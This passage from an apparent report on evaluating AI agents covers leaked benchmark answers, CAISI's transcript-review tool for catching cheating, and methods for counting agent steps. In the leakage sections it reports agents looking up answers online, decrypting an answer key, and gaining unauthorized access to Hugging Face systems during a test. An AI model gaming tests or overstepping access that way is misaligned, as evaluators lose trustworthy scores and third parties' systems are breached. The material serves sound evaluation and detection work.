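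They also used a Cox model, a standard method in medical research for studying how soon an event happens, in this case the agent's first correct answer. For an agent that hasn't yet answered correctly, the model's hazard ratio is roughly how many times as likely it is to do so on a given turn if it has already seen the explicit answer. The ratios ranged from 2.2 to 8.9 across the six benchmarks. The highest is very uncertain (its 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 32) because it rests on only five leaks, and the lowest narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, on all six benchmarks, agents that had seen the answer tended to get it right sooner. A leak can therefore make an agent look more efficient as well as more accurate, which matters when comparing step counts.

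We shouldn't expect leaks to be as frequent on, say, a private set of research mathematics problems as on these medical benchmarks, because far fewer websites would copy the problems. But other agents have the same weakness. For 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer. This made little difference to its score, which was 99% with search and 97% without.

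Valyu, an agent that searches curated professional sources, had no such leaks on those 100 questions. Wang and colleagues then tried it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, which draws its questions from abstracts in PubMed, a medical literature database that Valyu can search. It found leaks for at least 65 of them. Restricting an agent's sources gives little protection if the test's questions come from those same sources.

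### Reading the transcripts

A transcript, or trajectory, shows where an answer came from, but there is a lot to read. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) analyzed almost 6,400 transcripts from its recent tests, each equivalent to dozens of pages. A small sample can miss rare leaks. If 1% of runs are affected, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of missing them all.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, built a tool to review its own past agent tests. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how it works:

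1. The evaluators write a list of known ways to get an answer improperly on that benchmark, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
2. They give this list to three language models, along with the transcript, the agent's mark and the intended solution.
3. Each model reports any suspicious behavior, the messages where it occurs, and its confidence from 1 to 10.
4. The tool averages the three models' confidence and flags the run if the average is at least 5.

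Staff then checked the cases in which an improper method had succeeded. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, CAISI found that GPT-5 solved challenges three times by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, and o3 did so once. It found no such cases for the other models. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a later version of the software that already contained the bug fix. Agents also found one Cybench answer in a configuration file that CAISI had accidentally left within their reach, so blocking the web would not have prevented this. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed other cases.

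Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used language models to help review logs from a much larger collection of 21,730 runs. They too found agents searching Hugging Face for the benchmark instead of solving the task.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but will never see the cases that reviewers miss. Disagreements between reviewers are also useful, since they often reveal an unclear rule. Some of CAISI's own rules were unclear or missing; for example, it had never told the agents that they couldn't look up Cybench answers.

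CAISI still calls such lookups cheating because its definition depends on what the evaluator meant to measure, not on what the model understood. This definition is sensible for deciding whether a score is valid, since a copied answer is not evidence of hacking skill even if the rules allowed it, but it would be a poor basis for judging a model's honesty.

### A working procedure

A tester can combine these methods in the steps below, which include notes on any loss of realism.

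1. Decide whether search belongs to the task. If the score is supposed to show what a model can work out by itself, turn search off. This costs almost nothing on GPQA. It costs more on Humanity's Last Exam, because real researchers look things up, and search raised scores there a lot even though the exam's makers required "non-searchable" questions, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).
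2. Restrict the sources if search stays on, and tell the agent the rules. A blocklist preserves most of the web but misses unknown copies, and blocking a site such as GitHub also removes useful documentation. A list of approved sites is safer, but the agent can't find a helpful page that nobody thought to include. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and in its hacking tests it allows only software installation and certain approved sites. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents. This makes comparisons fairer, but doesn't test how well an agent copes with the live web.
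3. Keep the answers off any machine the agent can reach, and mark its responses on a separate one. This costs nothing in realism, because real problems don't come with an answer key. Encrypting the key isn't enough. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), that model recognized the test it was taking and decrypted the answers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face's systems during a test while looking for the benchmark's solutions, as Fortune (2026) reported.
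4. Review every trajectory with a tool like CAISI's, and have a person check the flags. This doesn't affect realism, but it takes money and full logs. Wang and colleagues spent $221 on their reviewing model, compared with $384 on running Tongyi Deep Research. Many commercial agents return only a summary and a list of links, so a tester may have to choose between a popular product and one whose work is open to inspection.
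5. Run the affected items again with the source blocked, including those the agent got wrong the first time. Otherwise luck can only lower the score. The cost in realism is the same as for a blocklist, but it applies to only a few items. The new trajectories need checking too, because the agent may find another copy.
6. Publish the scores from before and after the correction, the number of affected items and the list of blocked sites. For a private test, keep the search logs private, because an agent's queries often repeat the question. The queries also reach the search company, which is another reason to turn search off when the task doesn't need it.

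Suppose an agent with web search answers 160 of 198 questions correctly. The review confirms that it found the answers to ten of them online, and it got nine of those ten right. When the tester blocks the pages and runs the ten again, the agent gets six right. The tester could treat these ten questions in several ways:

| Treatment of the ten questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep the original marks | 160 of 198 (80.8%) |
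| Mark them all wrong | 151 of 198 (76.3%) |
| Leave them out | 151 of 188 (80.3%) |
| Use the new runs | 157 of 198 (79.3%) |

Marking all ten questions wrong penalizes the agent for questions it could have solved anyway. Leaving them out makes the test slightly easier here, because the agent finds these ten harder than the rest. The new runs give the best estimate of what it can do without the leaked answers, though several runs of each question would be better than one. Marking the ten questions wrong is still reasonable if the rules clearly banned such lookups and the tester wants to enforce those rules.

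For Claude Opus 4.6's result on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Anthropic blocked a list of sites, had another Claude model review every transcript, and checked the flagged ones by hand. It marked the confirmed cases wrong. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an improved detector later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Anthropic also tested the model on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require web search, so it couldn't turn search off. When the improved detector flagged 11 answers from a team of agents, Anthropic extended its blocklist and ran those questions again. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, only five of 11 flagged answers were still right after the rerun, and Anthropic lowered that score from 82.62% to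 82.07%. Models differ in what share of the leaked answers they could have found honestly, so a tester has to measure it each time.

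## Counting the steps to an answer

Two agents can reach the same correct answer with very different amounts of work. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that GPT-6.1 Sol solved with three tool calls and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved with 15. Both get the same accuracy score for the task, so evaluators who want to see the difference also count steps.

Each extra step makes a run slower and more expensive, because the model usually has to process the whole history of the run again at every turn. If each turn adds h tokens to that history, the model processes about h × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n turns, which is 55h for 10 turns and 210h for 20. In practice the growth is a little slower. For the typical model among the 27 that Liu, Tan and colleagues tested, runs with twice as many turns used about three times as many tokens.

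Each step is also a chance to go wrong. If each step has a 98% chance of success and any failure ruins the run, a 10-step run succeeds 82% of the time and a 50-step run only 36%. These rates are too low for agents that notice and fix their mistakes, but fixing them takes more steps. A high step count can also be a sign of wasted work, such as opening the same file repeatedly, although some repetition is useful, such as checking a blurry receipt twice.

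### One run, several counts

In the earlier run on the n² + n + 1 problem, the model ran a Python loop twice, the first time without a print command, and then submitted 95. Suppose the prompt was 400 tokens, the model wrote 350, 80 and 170 tokens in its three turns, and each tool result added 10.

| Unit | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | 7 | The remainder rule, the two remainders that qualify, the estimate of 96, the missing print command, the counts of 48 and 47, and the total |
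| Model turns | 3 | Two with code and one with the answer |
| Tool calls | 2 | The two Python calls, or 3 if submitting the answer counts |
| Tokens written | 600 | The model's output |
| Tokens read and written | 2,610 | The output, plus 400, 760 and 850 tokens of input |

Reasoning steps are the hardest to count consistently, because another reader could merge the last three into one and count five. The other units are clearer, but researchers disagree about which one to call a step. *AgentCompass* (2026), a paper on software for running many agent benchmarks, counts each model output as one step, along with any tool call and its result. That makes three steps here. *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as a tool, its inputs and its result, which makes two.

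### The same work in fewer steps

Suppose an agent has to read ten files before it can answer:

| How it reads them | Turns | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| One file at a time | 10 | 10 |
| Ten calls in a single turn | 1 | 10 |
| One script that opens all ten | 1 | 1 |

The agent reads the same ten files with each method. The second method may save time, but only if the harness runs the ten calls at once, and the third may save time only if the script is quick.

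Liu, Tan and colleagues saw much the same thing when four models audited an expense claim with 32 receipts. All four succeeded.

| Model | Tool calls | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 50 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 73 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85 | 58 |

Sol combined the receipts into four sheets, so it had fewer images to read. Terra read each receipt separately but sent all 32 requests in two turns. Sol is the most efficient by tool calls, and Terra by turns.

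The same pattern held on average over the 151 tasks that GPT-6 Astra, Terra and Sol all solved. Astra made fewer calls per task than Terra (14.7 against 18.1) but took over 60% more turns (15.8 against 9.7). On a slightly larger set of shared successes, Astra also used about 65,000 more tokens per task. For all 27 models, the number of turns predicted token use better than the number of calls did. Someone worried about cost should therefore look at turns before calls, or at the tokens themselves.

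### Average steps per task

The simplest measure adds up the steps S taken on each of N tasks and divides by N:

average steps = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N)/N

An agent that takes 4, 6 and 20 steps on three tasks averages 10 steps, although it takes 6 or fewer on two of them. The median, 6, is worth reporting too.

In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) used the average number of steps to study agents that operate a computer. The agents could click and type, and in one condition they could also call ready-made tools. Installing an extension in a code editor takes at least four steps by clicking but only one tool call. With a limit of 50 steps, the tools lowered OpenAI o3's average from 44.8 steps to 32.1 and raised its accuracy from 12.8% to 25.2%. Steps fell partly because one tool call can replace several clicks.

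A lower average number of steps doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, although Jia and colleagues treat it as a sign of them. In most of their experiments, they offered the agent only the tools relevant to the program it was using. When they offered Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once, its average fell from 11.4 steps to 8.8, but its accuracy also fell, from 20.5% to 15.5%. An agent can save steps by giving up early or by finding a leaked answer. The average also depends on the step limit and on how the tester treats failed runs.

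### The ratio to a reference solution

Ten steps may be a lot for one task and very few for another. One way to adjust for this is to divide by the number of tool calls in a reference solution:

ratio = agent's calls/reference calls

*Earth-Agent* (2025) introduced this measure under the name "efficiency" for a satellite data benchmark with reference solutions from geoscience experts. The name is confusing because a higher number means more calls. Testers average the ratio over tasks, so tasks with short reference solutions can have a large effect. If the reference solutions for two tasks take 2 and 10 calls and the agent takes 6 and 10, the average ratio is 2, but the agent made only 1.33 times as many calls in total.

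*RS-Claw* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that looks up tool descriptions when it needs them. The usual approach is to put all 104 descriptions in the prompt. These are the results with GPT-5, where the number of turns is the tokens per question divided by the tokens per turn.

| | All tools in the prompt | RS-Claw |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| Ratio to the reference | 2.43 | 3.38 |
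| Turns per question | 6.1 | 13.5 |
| Input tokens per question | 134,000 | 107,000 |

RS-Claw uses more calls and turns but fewer tokens, because each turn is much shorter. The difference in calls also depends on whether looking up a description counts as a call.

A harness can also shift work to components that the ratio doesn't count. *RSure-Agent* (2026) adds a verifier that checks what the tools return. With GPT-5, RSure-Agent had a ratio of 1.79, compared with 2.41 for Earth-Agent. The count includes the follow-up calls that the verifier triggers, but not the verifier's own computation.

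The bigger problem is that the reference solution is just one that worked, and it may not be the shortest. In one of Liu, Tan and colleagues' examples, Astra did in one Python call what took Kimi-K3.1-Pro eight. If the reference solution had used those eight calls, Astra's ratio for that part of the task would be 0.125.

Evaluators can calculate the shortest route when they know exactly what each tool needs and produces. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) built a set of 100 artificial tools specified in this way. To move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM, an agent needs the appointment's identifier, which the search tool supplies. A program that tries all sequences of one call, then all sequences of two, finds that the shortest route is to search and then update. An agent that also opens the appointment to check that it's the right one makes three calls, for a ratio of 1.5,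 but many users would prefer that agent. This way of finding the shortest route doesn't work with a general Python tool, which can do almost anything in one call.

### Matching a reference sequence

Evaluators can also check whether the agent used the same tools as the reference solution. Suppose the reference sequence is search, read, convert, calculate, and the agent's is search, search, read, calculate, convert. Under the definitions in *Earth-Agent* and *RS-Claw*, it gets these scores:

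| Measure | Share of the reference sequence that counts as matched | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any order | Tools that the agent used at some point | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| In order | Tools that the agent used in the right order, ignoring extra calls | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Exact match | Tools before the first difference | 1 of 4 (25%) |

The repeated search at the start halves the agent's exact-match score, which would otherwise be 50%. *EO-Gym* (2026) has measures with almost the same names but gives no partial credit, so this agent would score 100% on the first and 0% on the other two. Under those rules, GPT-4.1-mini scored 70% for any order and 37% for exact match.

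Another option is to calculate precision, the share of the agent's calls that match the reference, and recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made. *T1-Bench* (2026) uses both and counts repeated calls separately. In the example, precision is 80% and recall is 100%.

All these measures penalize an agent that takes another valid route. An agent that does all four jobs in one Python script scores zero on every row of the table, even if its answer is right. *TerraBench* (2026) also accepts any tool from the same group as the reference tool, which gives credit for close substitutes but not for the script. The reference sequence may also reflect how one model tends to solve problems. In *Agent-X*, a language model drafted the reference solutions and people corrected them, so agents built on similar models might match them more easily.

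A better match can come with less accurate answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried a version of RS-Claw that showed the agent every tool's name from the start. With the model Qwen3-32b, the any-order score rose from 50% to 58%, but accuracy fell from 33% to 26%.

A sequence match does more damage when a benchmark uses it to decide whether the agent succeeded. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 runs on four tool-use benchmarks and disagreed with the official mark on 92 (18.5%). The causes included insisting on one path, wrong answer keys and unreliable AI judges. A sequence match helps locate where an agent left the expected route, but it is a poor measure of whether the agent's route was good.

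### The share of calls that helped

Liu, Tan and colleagues tried to measure useful work without requiring a particular route. Three experts independently solved each of their 191 tasks. The team then combined the solutions into an "evidence graph", a network of the facts and results that can support the answer. For an expense claim, these might include what a receipt shows, the policy on alcohol, and the conclusion that the claim breaks it. A program then labels each of the agent's tool calls:

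1. A call that fails is an error.
2. A call identical to an earlier successful one is a repeat.
3. Any other call is effective if it is the first to establish something on the graph, or if it prepared the way for such a call, for example by writing a script that the agent later ran.
4. The rest are redundant.

The Effective Interaction Rate for one task is:

rate = effective calls/all calls

Submitting the answer doesn't count as a call. An agent's overall rate is the average over the tasks it solved. In the example at the start of this section, Sol made two effective calls out of three (67%) and DeepSeek made two out of 15 (13%). The n² + n + 1 run would presumably get 50%, because the Python call without a print command established nothing.

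This rate is fairer to agents that take unusual routes than matching a sequence, because reading a receipt by eye and using a text-recognition tool can establish the same fact. But an agent that does both gets credit only once, so the rate penalizes double-checking. It also doesn't reflect the amount of work, since 3 effective calls out of 3 and 30 out of 30 both give 100%. Kimi-K3.1-Pro needed fewer calls than the older Kimi-K3 on the tasks both solved (27.0 against 29.7), yet its rate was 2.6 points lower.

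The labels themselves can be wrong. The graph may lack a fact that none of the three experts needed, and a call may get credit for revealing something the agent never used. If u is the true share of useful calls, m the share of useful calls that the program misses, and e the share of useless calls that it credits, the measured rate is:

u(1 − m) + (1 − u)e

With u at 80%, m at 10% and e at zero, the measured rate is 72%, or 8 points too low. Liu, Tan and colleagues describe how to estimate these errors by having two people label the calls without seeing the program's labels. The researchers would accept a miss rate of up to 10%, but they report no results from such a check. On the tasks that both models solved, Astra's rate was about 8 points higher than Terra's. If the program missed 10% of Terra's useful calls and none of Astra's, that alone could explain the gap. The 29-point gap between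 Gemini-4-Argon and Gemini-3.8-Flash is much harder to explain this way.

### Do human steps predict agent steps?

GAIA, a set of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants that Grégoire Mialon and colleagues released in 2023, grades difficulty by the steps a person takes to reach the answer. The question writers recorded how many steps they took and which tools they used. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and no more than five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. The boundaries are loose, and Mialon and colleagues acknowledged that "step" and "tool" have no single definition.

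The levels predicted which questions the agents of the time would fail. GPT-4 with plugins solved about 30% of Level 1, 10% of Level 2 and none of Level 3, while people solved 94%, 92% and 87%. The number of steps an agent will take is harder to predict. Jia and colleagues grouped their computer tasks by how many useful tool calls people had identified for each. Tasks with more of these calls tended to take an agent more steps even when it could only click and type, so human judgments can roughly order tasks by the number of steps they take.

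Expert call counts don't reliably predict how many calls an agent will make. On the satellite benchmark, Earth-Agent with GPT-5 made 3.55 times as many calls as the experts on tasks with spectral data, but only 1.53 times as many on tasks with ordinary color images. At those rates, a task that took an expert ten calls would take this agent about 36 with spectral data or about 15 with color images.

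Agents also differ from each other. These are some of the average step counts in *AgentCompass*, for a scientific programming test, a web research test and two tests of fixing software:

| Model | SciCode | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 30.2 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.3 | 21.6 | 46.6 | 31.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.1 | 16.2 | 67.8 | 60.6 |
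| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4.0 | 27.4 | 76.3 | 99.6 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Gemini took five times as many steps as Claude, so no single human step count could predict both. Gemini still scored lower, solving 44% of the tasks in one harness and 63% in another, while Claude solved 77% in both. But GLM-5.2 took three times as many steps as Claude and solved more tasks, about 82%.

The step counts in the SciCode column look oddly uniform. *AgentCompass* attributes the low counts to the test's constrained workflow. The 80 problems have 338 scored parts, or 4.2 per problem, which almost matches the average number of steps. The harness may therefore be recording one step per part, even though a model can use tools for up to 30 rounds within each part. If so, the column mostly shows how the test divides its problems. *AgentCompass* also ran both software tests in two harnesses but gives only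 one step count per model, without naming the harness.

### Comparing counts from two harnesses

To compare agents fairly, the tester should give them the same items, starting files and tools, and the same rules on sending several calls at once. Small differences between tools can also change the number of calls. In Liu, Tan and colleagues' harness, the tool for reading files returns at most 2,000 lines, so an agent needs three calls to read a 5,000-line file that another harness might return in one. Their Python tool also starts afresh with each call, so an agent may have to load its data again. They ran all 27 models in one harness with the same 27 tools to avoid such differences, but a model may work differently in the harness its developer built for it.

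When the harnesses have to differ, the report of the results should include:

- turns, tool calls and tokens as separate figures, with medians as well as averages
- whether the counts include submissions, failed calls, turns without a call, and automatic retries
- how the tester counted work by helper models, such as a verifier or a model that summarizes the history
- the trajectories, or for a private test at least a log of each call's type and turn number, so that others can recount

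Suppose harness A reports an average of 8 steps and harness B reports 14 for the same items, but A counts turns, while B counts tool calls and includes the submission. Recounting from the logs with one script gives 8 turns and 13 calls for A, and 9 turns and 13 calls for B, so the actual difference is one turn. If the logs aren't available, the tester can run one model through both harnesses to see how far the counts differ, but the difference may change for a model that makes more calls per turn.

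## Reading accuracy and steps together

Readers need both accuracy and step count, because an agent can keep its step count very low by guessing every answer immediately, and an agent with no step limit can take vastly more steps to gain a point or two of accuracy. Even together, the two numbers can be misleading, because the average step count depends on which runs the tester includes.

### Which runs to average

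Suppose two agents take the same ten items with a limit of 20 steps per item. Agent A solves six easy items in 4 steps each. Agent B solves the same six just as quickly, solves three harder ones in 14 steps each, and runs out of steps on the last. B's average over its successes is (6 × 4 + 3 × 14)/9, or 7.3 steps, compared with 4 for A. B looks less efficient, although it matched A on the six easy items and solved three more.

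Averaging over all ten runs doesn't reliably fix this, because the result then depends on how A fails:

| Runs in the average | A, if it works until the limit on items it can't solve | A, if it gives up on them after 2 steps | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| All ten runs | 10.4 | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| The six items both solved | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Only the last row compares the agents on the same work. Liu, Tan and colleagues make this kind of comparison in their tool-use benchmark. Over all 191 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 21 tool calls and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 17. On 91 tasks that both solved, the averages were 14.5 and 13.8. Opus solved 39 more tasks than Sonnet, so much of the gap over all tasks probably came from Opus working on tasks that were too hard for Sonnet.

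The drawback is that the items both agents solve are mostly easy. Liu, Tan and colleagues picked out the 93 tasks that six other models had all solved, and 87 of them were routine. Only 18 tasks were solved by all 27 models, so a set shared by many agents may be too small to use, and on a 30-item benchmark it could be empty.

Reports should therefore give separate turn and token counts for failures. All 27 models took more turns when they failed, typically about twice as many. Kimi-K3 failed 31% of the tasks and used 77% of its tokens on them. Separating failures by how they ended also helps. On 52 tasks that MiMo-V2.6-Pro and MiMo-V2.6-Flash both failed, Pro averaged 62 turns and Flash 44. On the eight where both submitted a wrong answer, Pro took fewer turns than Flash (87 against 97). Eight tasks are too few to show which model fails in fewer turns, but the comparison across all 52 clearly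 depends on what stopped the runs.

### Accuracy at each step limit

A tester can avoid choosing which runs to average by plotting the share of items that each agent has solved by each step. Both agents in the example reach 60% at step 4. A stays there, and B rises to 90% at step 14. B's curve is never below A's, so B solves at least as many items at any step limit.

Only a submitted answer should count as solving the item. An agent that writes the right answer at step 5, doubts it and submits it at step 12 has taken 12 steps. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends a similar rule for robots navigating to a goal. The robot must signal that it is done, because otherwise it may have stumbled on the goal without recognizing it.

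The tester can draw the whole curve from one set of runs with a generous limit. But an agent told it had only ten steps might have used fewer, so the curve may understate its accuracy under a real ten-step limit. A tester who cares about a particular limit should run the agent with that limit and tell the agent what the limit is.

### Runs stopped by the limit

If the harness stops an unfinished run at 20 steps, we know only that the agent would have needed more than 20 steps to succeed, and it might never have succeeded. Statisticians call this a right-censored observation, and *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats runs that time out as right-censored. Leaving these runs out, or recording them as if the agent had finished in 20 steps, makes the agent look faster than it is.

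The standard tool for such data is a survival curve, which here shows the share of items still unsolved after each step. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates it as a product:

share unsolved after step t = product of (1 − d/n) over the steps up to t

Suppose an agent attempts ten items and solves four at step 4, two at step 8 and one at step 14. A server fault cuts off one run after step 10, and the other two reach the 20-step limit. The estimated share unsolved is the product of (1 − d/n) over the steps, where n is the number of runs still going just before a step and d is the number the agent solves at that step. After step 14, this share is (1 − 4/10) × (1 − 2/6) × (1 − 1/3), or 27%, so the agent has solved an estimated 73%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would give 70%, and dropping it would give 78%.

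If no run ends early, Kaplan–Meier gives the same result as simple counting, as *Too much information* (2022) notes in a study of logic-solving programs. The survival curve is then the accuracy curve upside down. The method becomes useful when runs have different limits or some stop for outside reasons.

The method assumes that, given what a run has already shown, stopping it is unrelated to how it would have ended. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that fixed step limits plausibly meet this condition, because the harness sets them in advance. Its limits ranged from 7 steps on one benchmark to 50 on another. The assumption fails if a tester stops runs that look hopeless.

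Once an agent submits a wrong answer, it has finished and cannot solve the item in that run. Suppose an agent solves six of ten items at step 4, submits wrong answers to two at step 5, solves one at step 14 and reaches the step limit on the last. It has solved 70%. If the tester enters the two wrong answers as censored, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 80%, because censoring treats them as items the agent might still have solved. Runs with wrong answers should stay in the count as unsolved until the limit.

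The restricted mean summarizes the survival curve in one number, the area under it up to the step limit. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to measure how long agents delay a particular action within 20 steps. When applied to steps to a correct answer, it counts every unsolved item as 20 steps. A then averages 10.4 and B 8.6, and A gains nothing by giving up early. The result depends on the limit, and with a limit of 14 steps both agents would average 8.0.

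FrontierMath gives an agent a budget of 1,000,000 tokens and forces it to submit an answer once it has used 660,000, but the number of steps this allows isn't fixed. If the harness recounts the agent's full history on every turn, an agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn reaches 660,000 on its 26th turn, and one that adds 20,000 reaches it on its eighth.

The forced submission also complicates the analysis, because the agent must answer even if it isn't ready. A correct forced answer counts toward accuracy at that budget, but a wrong one is weak evidence about what the agent could have done with more tokens. Epoch AI scores wrong and missing answers the same way, which is fine for measuring accuracy. For a survival curve, though, the log should distinguish voluntary submissions, forced submissions and runs that ended without a submission.

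### Do long runs cause errors?

In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 four-option questions about water chemistry. The agent has 24 steps to write an input file for the PHREEQC simulator, run it, find the relevant number in the output and choose an option. They ran GPT-5.1 three times on every question, for 600 runs in total. The last column below gives GPT-5.1's accuracy at each step limit, calculated by adding up their counts.

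| Steps | Runs | Correct | Accuracy of these runs | Share of all 600 runs solved by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 311 | 157 | 50.5% | 26.2% |
| 8–11 | 193 | 104 | 53.9% | 43.5% |
| 12–15 | 57 | 19 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| 16–19 | 28 | 11 | 39.3% | 48.5% |
| 20–24 | 11 | 1 | 9.1% | 48.7% |

Runs of 12 or more steps were clearly less accurate. The 9% at the bottom is much less certain because it comes from only 11 runs, which give a Wilson interval of about 2% to 38%.

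Difficult questions could cause both the long runs and the errors, so it doesn't follow that the agent should stop after 11 steps. Suppose an agent gets 80% of easy questions right and 20% of hard ones, however long it takes. If its short runs include 400 on easy questions and 100 on hard ones, they are 68% accurate. If its long runs include 20 on easy questions and 80 on hard ones, they are 32% accurate. These totals are much like the real ones, even though the number of steps has no effect on accuracy in this example.

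Comparing runs on the same question removes differences in difficulty. The data would allow this, since GPT-5.1 got 118 of the 200 questions right in some runs and wrong in others. Agarwal and colleagues similarly compared short and long attempts at AIME and GPQA Diamond problems of similar difficulty, and found that which were more accurate depended on the model. On hard problems, DeepSeek's R1 was right in 61% of short attempts and 48% of long ones, while Qwen3-32B was right in 22% of short attempts and 45% of long ones.

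These comparisons still can't show whether run length affects accuracy, because the model controls how long it works. An early mistake, such as a faulty input file, can lead to both extra steps and a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-5.1's long runs to retries after such mistakes.

An experiment could settle whether long runs cause errors. Whenever a run reached step 11 without an answer, the harness would randomly either make the agent answer immediately or let it continue to step 24. If long runs cause errors, the agent would do better when it had to answer immediately. The result is hard to predict, because GPT-5.1 got 31 of its 96 longer runs right and blind guessing at step 11 would have got about 24. But splitting 96 runs into two groups gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points for the difference in accuracy, so the tester would need several times as many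 runs.

The relationship also varies between models. Claude Opus 4.6 used all 24 steps on 68% of the questions it failed. GPT-5.2 did so on only 10% of its failures, because it usually submitted a wrong answer after about its typical number of steps. A higher step limit might therefore help Opus, but probably wouldn't help GPT-5.2 much.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 23.5%, largely because it reached the limit without answering on 117 of the 200 questions. Of the 50 readable answers it submitted, 47 (94%) were correct, though those were probably the easier questions. In this version of the test, the agent received an outline of the simulator's output and had to look up the sections it wanted. When Zhang and colleagues instead gave the model up to 100,000 characters of the output itself, only 57 runs reached the limit and its score doubled to 47%.

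### When the experimenter sets the limit

Several experiments have varied the amount of reasoning directly, which gives better evidence about cause. Their results are fairly consistent if we separate limits on reasoning that are too tight from limits the model never reaches.

A tight token limit can make a model score lower with reasoning than without it. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems, with one token limit covering both reasoning and answer. The model scored 87% with reasoning off and a limit of 256 tokens, but only about 65% with reasoning on and a limit of 512. This mainly shows that unfinished solutions earn no credit, and a higher limit would presumably have removed much of the gap.

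Raising a model's token budget does little once the model has enough tokens. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that turning reasoning on raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added between 0.5 and 2.1 points across four model families. At the paper's medium setting, the models used only 7% to 20% of their budget, so a larger one could hardly have changed much. The paper therefore recommends reporting the number of tokens models use along with the budget.

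Forcing a model to continue past the point where it would stop can make its answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) added the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to finish early, and cut it off at a set budget of between 500 and 16,000 tokens. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and this happened sooner on easy problems. But the word "Wait" may also imply that the model has made a mistake, so the result is stronger evidence against forcing extra reasoning than against allowing it.

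More computation can also lower accuracy without making the reasoning longer. In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps several partial solutions going and extends the most probable ones. Accuracy fell or stayed flat as they kept more partial solutions, and for R1 and QwQ-32B it dropped sharply beyond two.

Extra tool calls seem more valuable on problems that need them. DeepSeek-v3.2's score on Project Euler doubled when its testers raised the limit from 20 calls to 200, as described earlier. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't easily replace a calculation that a model can't do without a tool. On the PHREEQC questions, asking the five stronger models to reason step by step without the simulator changed their accuracy by between −4 and +8 points. Giving them the simulator added between 15 and 41.5 points to each model's better score without it.

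An experiment on reasoning length should change only the length limit. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "some", points out that switching between effort levels can also change the prompt, whereas cutting off the reasoning at a set length does not. Requesting a length in the prompt isn't enough, because the model may not match it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024.

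Training or steering a model to be concise also changes more than length. In *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space*, Hou, Li and You (2026) adjusted the internal states of four small models and cut their token use by 12% to 53%, while accuracy rose by up to 12.1%. This is a promising way to improve a model, but the new reasoning may be better as well as shorter. Most of these experiments used small models or fairly easy questions, so they don't show where the useful limit lies for a frontier agent on research problems.

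### Scores that combine accuracy and steps

The safest way to combine the two measures is to plot them. An agent is on the accuracy–cost frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. These are some of the results that Liu, Tan and colleagues report for their 43 strategy tasks, averaged over successes and failures:

| Model | Tasks solved | Tool calls per task | Tokens per task |
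|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 39.5% | 21.2 | 1.27 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9% | 22.6 | 1.30 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.2% | 23.9 | 0.81 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.5% | 24.8 | 0.79 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.1% | 26.2 | 0.93 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.5% | 34.2 | 2.46 million |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 65.1% | 62.4 | 4.85 million |

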